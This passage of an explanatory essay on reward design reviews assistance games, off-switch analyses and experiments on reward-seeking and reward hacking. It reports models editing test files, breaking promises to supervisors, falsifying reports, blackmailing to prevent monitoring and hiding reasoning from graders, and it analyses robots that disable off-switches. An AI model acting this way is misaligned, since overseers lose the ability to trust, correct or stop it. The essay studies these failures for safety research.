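where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the agent's actions, and θ is what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The agent's goal is to maximise the person's reward throughout, and all it lacks is knowledge, so it has a reason to watch and ask questions. The person has a reason to teach.

The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from a person's behaviour by assuming that they are acting as well as they can on their own. Acting that way can be a poor way to teach. In an example from the same paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.53 to the person and a staple 0.47. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would learn only that paperclips are worth more than staples, estimate a paperclip's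 value at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 47.7. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.06 less to them, a robot that interprets this choice correctly will make 50 of each, worth 50.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. It gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early blocks were wrong. A network that predicts the plan and the player's next action, combined with an AlphaZero-style search over possible moves, did much better.

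They then tested this assistant with real players, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper got 1.7, and an expert human got 4.0. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often broke the other misplaced ones. This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully while uncertain about its goal. But in training, the researchers took each plan from a collection of houses and could score every block against that plan. Nobody can score an agent's actions this way for most human wishes.

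*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a result with a similar condition. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. However, the guarantee requires the person, as well as the assistant, to follow a prescribed learning method, and it assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round.

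### Learning a reward while acting on it

An agent that learns its reward from people as it works may be able to affect what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analyse this danger in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Success is worth 10 points to a would-be banker and 1 point to a would-be doctor. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. The child learns nothing from her reply, because the choice of parent already determined it.

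Unriggability, the weaker of the two properties defined earlier, forbids this. If h is everything that happens and R is the reward learned from it, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

has to be the same for every policy π. The child's process breaks this rule, since one policy always leads to banking and another always leads to medicine.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses a point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it would get 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor, even though asking the father would have been better for either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never makes a guaranteed sacrifice of this kind if its learning is unriggable and it plans optimally.

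An agent may also avoid learning. In one of their grid-world experiments, both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asks them, it gives each career half weight. It therefore values going straight for the banker's money at 4.9, more than it could get after asking. So it never asks, and it gets −0.1 by the correct reward when it could easily have got 0.9.

Unriggability doesn't prevent all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it earns the point when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance of applying, so the average is unchanged and the process is unriggable. But the program will swap them, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

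The stronger property, uninfluenceability, rules this out because the agent can only discover the right reward, not change it. The child's process would qualify if the parents were certain to agree, since asking either one would then reveal the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a general fix. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour can write it itself. If the agent instead has to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if it had never been switched on, forging what is in the envelope doesn't change its goal.

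Inverse reward design has this protection as long as the only evidence is a proxy written before the agent started. An assistance game has it in principle, because θ is fixed in advance and people's answers are only evidence about θ. In practice, the protection depends on the agent's model of how people answer. If the model leaves out the effect of flattery or pressure, the agent can get the answer it prefers through how it asks, without tampering with any reward signal.

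Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want the protection of an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance. This requirement conflicts with Silver and Sutton's hope of correcting the reward as problems appear. The risk of rigging also matters for reward modelling as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes it, where a user trains the reward model while the agent is learning from it.

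### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A person who walks around a puddle might dislike wet shoes or want a longer walk. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly how the person turns preferences into actions.

This ambiguity is often harmless, as when one reward is double the other. It becomes dangerous when two rewards match on everything observed so far but differ on something new, as with lava. Supporters of inverse reward design can reply that their agent keeps both candidates and acts cautiously, whereas an agent that settles on one may pick the wrong one. Watching people in several environments also narrows the range of candidate rewards, and researchers have developed measures of distance between rewards to tell whether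 the remaining differences matter.

A wrong model of the person is harder to deal with. Most algorithms assume that people choose optimally apart from random slips. But people also give too much weight to the near future and treat risk inconsistently. If someone who wants to lose weight keeps eating biscuits, an agent that takes them to be nearly rational will conclude that they don't mind being overweight, and more observations will only make it more confident. Skalse and Abate think no model of people will ever be completely right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. They cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which poor models caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

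The Minecraft research supports the more hopeful part of that finding. Simulated players trained only to maximise reward predicted real players' actions badly. Models that imitated real players and then planned ahead predicted them much better and generally produced the best assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues built these models from only 18 recorded sessions with five people, but people probably deceive themselves less when building houses than when dieting.

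It is difficult for an agent to learn both how people decide and what they want, because behaviour reflects only the combination. Someone who avoids lava may dislike it and choose sensibly, or may long to enter it and always do the opposite of what they want. Both explanations predict the same actions. The second is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to exclude it or others like it. According to Skalse and Abate's account of the theorems, such explanations remain among the solutions for any learner that favours the simplest combined explanation of preferences and decisions.

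An agent therefore needs some assumptions about people that don't come from watching them act. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* expresses optimism that agents can learn people's intentions, because most humans learn what others want. People probably do this partly by assuming that others are much like themselves. A language model may pick up similar assumptions from human writing, which describes people's regrets and mistakes as well as their choices.

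### An agent that thinks it has learned enough

Uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. Acting is worth some amount U to the person, and being off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know U. The advantage of waiting is

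$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi_H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where π_H(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The table gives the expected result for three levels of confidence, including when a person who is wrong 10% of the time makes the decision.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits for a person who never errs | Waits for a person who errs 10% of the time |
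|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

In this model, waiting for a perfect judge never makes things worse, and it helps whenever the robot has any doubt. With a fallible person, waiting is worse than acting once the robot is more than about 95% sure. Acting without waiting is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot applies the same reasoning when its confidence is misplaced. A robot that has wrongly ruled out dangerous lava will think the person reaching for the switch is mistaken.

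Later papers suggest that the conditions for deference are narrower. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI system has new reasons to disable the switch when it and the person see different things, and no incentive to defer when it sees everything the person sees. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recalls a further problem the original researchers had noticed, that a robot able to get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

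Making the agent permanently uncertain is a poor solution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. One could also object that deference is not always good for people. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by obeying every order. The objection is fair, but it assumes that the agent's model is good, and the off switch is a safeguard in case it isn't.

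A more promising reply combines uncertainty with a constraint on preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an assistance game in which the person's message includes whether they want the agent to shut down. It requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task. The agent's certainty about how to do the task would then give it no reason to ignore a shutdown command.

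### Language models

OpenAI combines similar ideas in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Model Spec on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

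This resembles treating instructions as evidence, though the Model Spec describes desired behaviour and doesn't require a model to calculate probabilities over rewards. It also includes correctability as a separate aim. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown, so a model is meant to defer whether or not it doubts its goal. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

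Other researchers use the same kind of inference to study a trained model's reward instead of its designer's. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking, and *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for checking and refining a language model's objectives.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model in an assistance game. One model would play a user with a hidden task, another would try to help over several messages, and a third would judge whether the task was complete. The assistant would have a reason to ask about ambiguous requests, and it would earn nothing for fooling the user if the judge detected the deception. For a coding assistant, they suggest using a set of tests as the hidden goal, including some the user doesn't know about, so that the assistant would benefit from finding bugs the user missed.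 But the assistant would be uncertain only about which tests it had to pass. Training would still treat passing them as everything the user wanted, so the agent would again be taking a proxy literally.

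## The view that rewards should be judged by the motives they produce

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training doesn't usually produce agents that take a proxy literally, with the reward itself as their goal. In Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, but that doesn't settle what the agent ends up caring about. If Turner is right, a designer has to judge a reward by the motives it produces as well as by how it ranks policies.

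### Reward as a training signal

In the GRPO update from the opening section, for example, a positive advantage makes an answer more likely. But the policy normally never receives the advantage as input, and nothing in the formula requires the policy to want a higher one.

Turner imagines somebody training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot may work out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, since pressing it would only train the robot to press buttons and would leave the room untidy.

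Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as going right did in CoinRun. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim in life.

Some learning algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the highest return, but only under conditions that no practical agent meets, such as taking every option into account. Turner points out that if people learned that way, they would be forced to travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

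This argument weakens the case against fixed rewards, because the theorems that predict the most harm concern agents that maximise a proxy. Turner advises designers to consider what kind of reasoning their rewards reinforce instead of looking for an objective that is safe to maximise.

The essay doesn't analyse what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model, an important gap that Turner acknowledged at the time. The robot starts training with no knowledge of rewards, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about graders, reward functions and cheating. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that the model can already form. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking agents more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect them.

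### Rewards that could produce kindness

Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), also thinks that designers should ask what motives a reward creates, and he calls for a research field devoted to the question. His main evidence that good answers exist is human beings. The brain's reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, somehow produces people who feel compassion and follow norms, at least sometimes.

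Almost all rewards in machine learning are what Byrnes calls "behaviourist", meaning that they depend only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Such a reward can penalise only the lies that the grader detects, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid detection. The agent might then cooperate while people are watching and look for opportunities to misbehave when they aren't. Byrnes is mostly concerned with future systems that learn in a brain-like way, but thinks the argument will also apply to language models if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning.

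Two attempts that leave the same record get the same reward, as the section on measurement explained. Byrnes would add the agent's thoughts to the record. Human social rewards seem to work like this, since people feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes also argues that if the brain's penalty for a nearby spider applied only while the spider was in view, people would learn to close their eyes. A penalty triggered by the thought of a nearby spider doesn't have this loophole.

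Byrnes doesn't claim to have a finished design. One obvious difficulty is that an agent rewarded for having good thoughts may learn to produce thoughts that merely look good to whatever is reading them. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes of its internal activity, may make the model better at avoiding detection.

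Turner and Byrnes disagree about how training shapes an agent's motives. Turner expects an agent to protect the values it learns early. An agent that cares about tidying up, for example, will avoid anything that would stop it caring. Byrnes expects continued training to fit the agent's motives ever more closely to the reward, including any mistakes in how it was specified. If the reward depends on human feedback, for instance, the agent might eventually coerce people into praising it. Stopping training early could prevent this, but might leave the agent with motives that work badly in unfamiliar situations.

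Turner and Byrnes both discuss people who refuse addictive drugs. Turner sees this as reassuring evidence that a learner doesn't have to be controlled by its reward. Byrnes considers the same behaviour from the position of a programmer who had written the person's reward function. To the programmer, the learner is defying that function, and some people even take medication that changes how rewarding the drug is. An AI system that edited its own rewards to protect its current values would be very hard to predict or correct.

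### Measuring what a model is trying to please

Neither essay reports an experiment, and such claims are difficult to test. As long as the grader rewards what the user asked for, a model motivated to help the user behaves exactly like one motivated to please the grader. Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals its motive. In one test, researchers asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number but left stray data in the prompt indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

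In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief, a method that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning.

They start with two copies of the same model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

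$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

where f is the feature, here list comprehensions, and R is the share of solutions that have it. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that took no notice of either party would have a gap near zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

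The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences. In earlier trials they described only one party's preference, and the models assumed that everyone else agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that European Union law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

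To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

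They then tested four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from an o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The grader's influence relative to users, leadership and EU law, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

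Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. In each experiment, the documents described leaders who wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
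|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the models believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. An evaluator who tested only that condition would have concluded that training made the model more honest. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

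Finally, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that behaviour.

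The evidence has several limits. The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. Most of the tasks were short, and models sometimes failed to recall the implanted beliefs in more complex ones. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model is indifferent to graders or that the documents failed to implant the belief. Training on the documents could also change a model in other ways, and future models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

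These results make it harder to assume that a model trained on the right tasks will come to care about the tasks, but they don't refute Turner's strict claim. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A model that breaks a promise to finish its work gets both, so it doesn't have to choose between them. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

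### Cheating that spreads, and the effect of permission

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models they had trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), learning to exploit the tests drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

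The Anthropic researchers found a simple remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they told the model in its instructions that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but the wider misconduct fell substantially, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment*.

The reward rule and the exploits it rewarded were the same with and without the statement, so the motives a reward produces depend partly on how the model interprets its own behaviour. One plausible explanation is that the model associates cheating without permission with dishonest characters, so rewarding it also strengthens their other traits, whereas cheating with permission is following instructions. Rogero cautions that researchers still don't understand well why the remedy works.

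Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results on a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3. They trained the model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The model learned to stop the program before the tests ran, or to return the expected outputs directly. They also gave it opportunities for unrelated misconduct, such as using blackmail to prevent a monitoring system from being installed, or framing a colleague to expand its own role. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. Models that had permission to cheat showed about as much misconduct as models that never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from permission, so the remedy may not work for every model.

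Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then described hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on these documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

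This failure raises a question about the reward-seeking experiments, which also implant beliefs through invented documents, because a model can evidently profess a belief that doesn't shape its later learning as expected. The coding-style results are probably less vulnerable. They depend on new facts about what graders prefer, and Jose and Stastny found that documents work better for creating a new association than for overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

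### Gaps in the remedy

Giving a model permission to cheat is most useful if the model stops cheating when the permission is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time while their training prompt hinted at it, but almost never after the researchers removed the hint. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalised it.

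That is good news only if nothing else in a conversation has the same effect as the original prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that requested wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. The model seemed well behaved without the prompt, but when the prompt was present it gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even though the prompt asked for helpful ones. The rate was 11.6% when the model had written its own training answers and 21.6% when another model had written them.

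In other experiments, quite different prompts brought the bad behaviour back, including some that meant the opposite of the original. For example, *Never adopt any unexpected characters* could trigger a persona that the researchers had tried to suppress with a prompt about adopting unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation, finding that prompts that bring back more of the behaviour put the network into an internal state closer to the one the original prompt produced.

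Dubiński and colleagues used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, so the gaps may be smaller in reinforcement learning. Their results with self-written answers suggest this for some models but not all. Even so, a developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts could easily miss the problem.

### The goblins

Rewards can also spread habits that nobody intended to teach. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to use metaphors about goblins and gremlins so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The main cause was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

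The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Developers then reused some of the models' outputs as training examples, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but used the words even more than GPT-5.4, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

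This seems to conflict with *Countdown-Code*, where the rewarded behaviour was largely limited to the prompt under which it was rewarded. The difference may be that the Countdown prompt pointed to the loophole, which linked the exploit to that prompt, whereas the Nerdy prompt called for playfulness without mentioning goblins, so the link was weaker. This is only a guess, since nobody has compared the two cases directly. Still, a designer cannot assume that a reward given in one setting will affect only that setting.

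### Flawless rewards and flawed ones

Suppose the coding agent from the opening section now has perfect tests, which accept all correct repairs and no others. Half of its attempts come from a tendency to fix the bug for the user, and half from a tendency to work out what the grader checks and satisfy that. If both succeed 60% of the time, their average advantages are equal, so training favours neither, and the perfect reward does not remove the tendency to satisfy the grader.

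A slightly flawed reward does worse, because training gradually favours the grader-pleasing tendency over the user-serving one. If each would normally pass 60% of tasks, but 5% of tasks have a loophole that only the grader-pleasing tendency exploits, always successfully, then its overall pass rate is 0.95 × 60% + 5% = 62%. The user-serving tendency still passes 60%.

When instructions are vague, even accurate grading might favour agents that try to please the grader, because an agent that studies what the grader will reward will more often guess correctly. The o3 run gives some support for this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about graders and oversight increased during the run, although successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks. They also found no sign of the broad model misconduct that Anthropic observed. The rewards were surely imperfect, but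 frequent cheating cannot explain the increase in reasoning about graders.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had a model write solutions under a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded every solution that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. The model still became more inclined to hack. Although the remaining solutions were honest, the researchers reported in an analysis added later that half of the reasoning samples behind them mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The researchers used imitation of selected examples rather than reinforcement learning, but a reward that checks only the final answer would have accepted all of those examples.

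A flawless reward can probably still teach a model to please its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that such a model might behave badly wherever it isn't graded or grading no longer influences it.

A flawed reward need not corrupt a model's character, as the experiments with permission show, but it still wastes training. Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat on nearly every problem with or without permission, and a user who needs working code gains little from a model that cheats, even if its character is intact. Permission also has to describe the exploit well enough to cover it, which is difficult when the developer doesn't yet know what the exploit will be.

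Developers could train models directly not to try to please graders, but this might only teach them what graders want to see. In Apollo Research's test with falsified reports, the late o3 checkpoint misbehaved 95.2% of the time, and 54.9% of its attempts included reasoning about graders or oversight. For the released o3, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the released model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its other reasons.

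## Can success be checked, and can the agent check it for itself?

A developer who cannot observe a model's motives can still check its results, ideally with checks the model can run itself. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argues that a successful AI system must be able to tell whether it is working correctly. Early chess programs followed rules that programmers had written for each kind of position. As the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways, and people had to keep fixing them. IBM's Deep Blue instead searched through possible continuations, so it could check for itself whether a move led to a good position.

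Deep Blue could check only part of its knowledge. It couldn't search to the end of a game, so it scored positions with a formula that people had tuned and that it couldn't test. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, by contrast, assessed and improved its own scoring formula. Sutton warns, "Never program anything bigger than your head". He argues that if people have to find a system's errors, the system cannot grow beyond what they can monitor and understand.

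In a note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) accepts that checking even simple knowledge is difficult. Saying that a book is on the table takes a few words, but confirming it involves the sights and sensations of picking the book up.

Every such check relies on something the system takes as given. TD-Gammon could correct its formula because the rules of backgammon determine who has won, but a coding agent has no comparable rule for whether it has solved a user's problem.

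### When checking is easier than solving

Some answers, such as a completed Sudoku grid, take much less work to check than to find. But *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, since people can write down a claim without finding out whether it is true.

According to *The Verification Horizon*, programming increasingly resembles essay writing, because coding agents can now produce complicated programs easily, but checking that a program does what the user wanted is still hard. Users leave many expectations unstated, and often discover one only when a program violates it. If an agent takes ten minutes to write a change and a reviewer needs an hour to check it, six reviewers are needed to keep up with one agent.

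The older intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one applies to exactly stated problems. For example, it is still easy to check that a program has sorted a list. But agents now take on many requests for which nobody has defined success exactly, and they produce solutions faster than people can produce reliable checks.

Checks that cover more of what users want also tend to depend more on judgement. For web pages, the Qwen Team found that a judge that only read the source code could be fooled by padding, so the team had an AI agent open and use each page in a browser. For large programs whose specifications leave most details open, another agent inspects the code over several rounds, but the team describes this as only an approximate check.

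Failures are hard to interpret too. Unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among programming tasks that one of the team's models never solved than among tasks it solved often. A developer who assumed the unsolved tasks were simply the hardest would waste training on many that no agent could fairly pass.

### A model that marks its own work

If checking requires judgement and expert reviewers are scarce, the model in training could act as the judge. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tried this with instructions that contain several requirements. A language model first turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For example, "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'" becomes three questions, about the number of points, their subject and the forbidden word. A judge answers each question separately,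 and the reward is the share of yes answers:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k$$

Here K is the number of questions, and J_k is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. An answer that meets two of the three requirements gets 2/3.

The checklist makes an unreliable judge more useful. When one external judge, a 20-billion-parameter model, gave a single verdict on each answer, it accepted 48% of correct answers and 34% of incorrect ones. When it considered one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the requirements that were met and 28% of those that weren't.

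Suppose a prompt has five requirements. With these rates, a correct answer gets an average checklist reward of 0.87, and an answer that misses one gets about 0.76. The difference of 0.12 is slightly smaller than the 0.14 difference between the two acceptance rates for single verdicts. But the checklist gives a much clearer signal, because the average of five independent verdicts has a standard deviation of about 0.15, while a single verdict is always 0 or 1 and has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. However, an incomplete answer still earns most of the checklist reward.

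Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. None of the AI judges had access to that program.

| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Unchanging copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model in training, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
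| The model in training, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| External model with 120 billion parameters | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rule-checking program | 500 | 88.9% |

Without safeguards, the model became a lenient judge of its own work, a failure that Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". The expected reward for a prompt x is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, J_\theta(x, y)$$

where π is the probability of writing the answer y, J is the judge's score for it, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network. With a separate judge, training can raise the total only by making highly scored answers more likely. When the same θ controls both parts, training can also raise it by making the scores more generous.

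To counter this leniency, the researchers also trained the model as a judge, using examples with known correct verdicts and some of its own recent answers on which its repeated verdicts largely agreed. They penalized yes verdicts on answers that had failed the checklist overall. Finally, they had the model judge each item eight times, which gave a slightly better result than three times.

Repeated judging reduces only random errors. If a judge is wrong 30% of the time at random, a majority of nine verdicts is wrong about 10% of the time. But if the judge has misread "at most 50 words" as "at least 50 words", all nine verdicts will be wrong. A model that judges its own answers is likely to have this problem, because it misreads the instruction the same way when answering and when judging.

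The unchanging copy gives some evidence of this. It couldn't become more lenient, yet the model learned nothing from training on its verdicts. Shared errors could explain this, although the copy may have been too weak a judge. The successful version needed outside help: its training included known verdicts, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the checklists. The gain was also modest, at three points in one short experiment on a kind of task that a program could have checked.

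### Why a corrupted reward cannot correct itself

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent needs outside help of this kind. They distinguish the true reward from the observed reward, which a faulty sensor or mistaken judge may have changed. Suppose their robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower can also bake cakes. The robot sees only the sensor readings, which are consistent with at least two different worlds.

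| Activity | Sensor reading | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking a cake | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world A the shower reading is wrong, and in world B the cake reading is wrong. The true rewards in each row add up to 1, so whatever the robot does, it averages half a point per step over the two worlds, and any gain in one is lost in the other. Every world has a mirror image like this with identical readings. Everitt and colleagues use this to show that if any kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case loss of even the best agent is at least half that of the worst agent.

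Real sensors don't fail in every conceivable way, so the researchers then assumed that rewards are misread in only a few situations and that good situations are plentiful. They could still construct cases in which an agent settles permanently in one of the worst situations. This can happen even to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, as inverse reward design recommends, because the robot gets a reading for the shower only while standing in it and so has nothing to check a false reading against.

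An agent can overcome garbled information about reward if it learns about one situation while in another. For instance, a supervisor could evaluate a description of the shower while the robot is in the kitchen, or the robot could learn from stories about what people value. If at most k places garble the information the robot receives, most reports about the shower will be correct when they come from more than 2k places. With one bad place, reports from three places are enough. A single place that the designers have made safe, such as their laboratory, is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that under these conditions an agent that can move around freely will learn the true reward.

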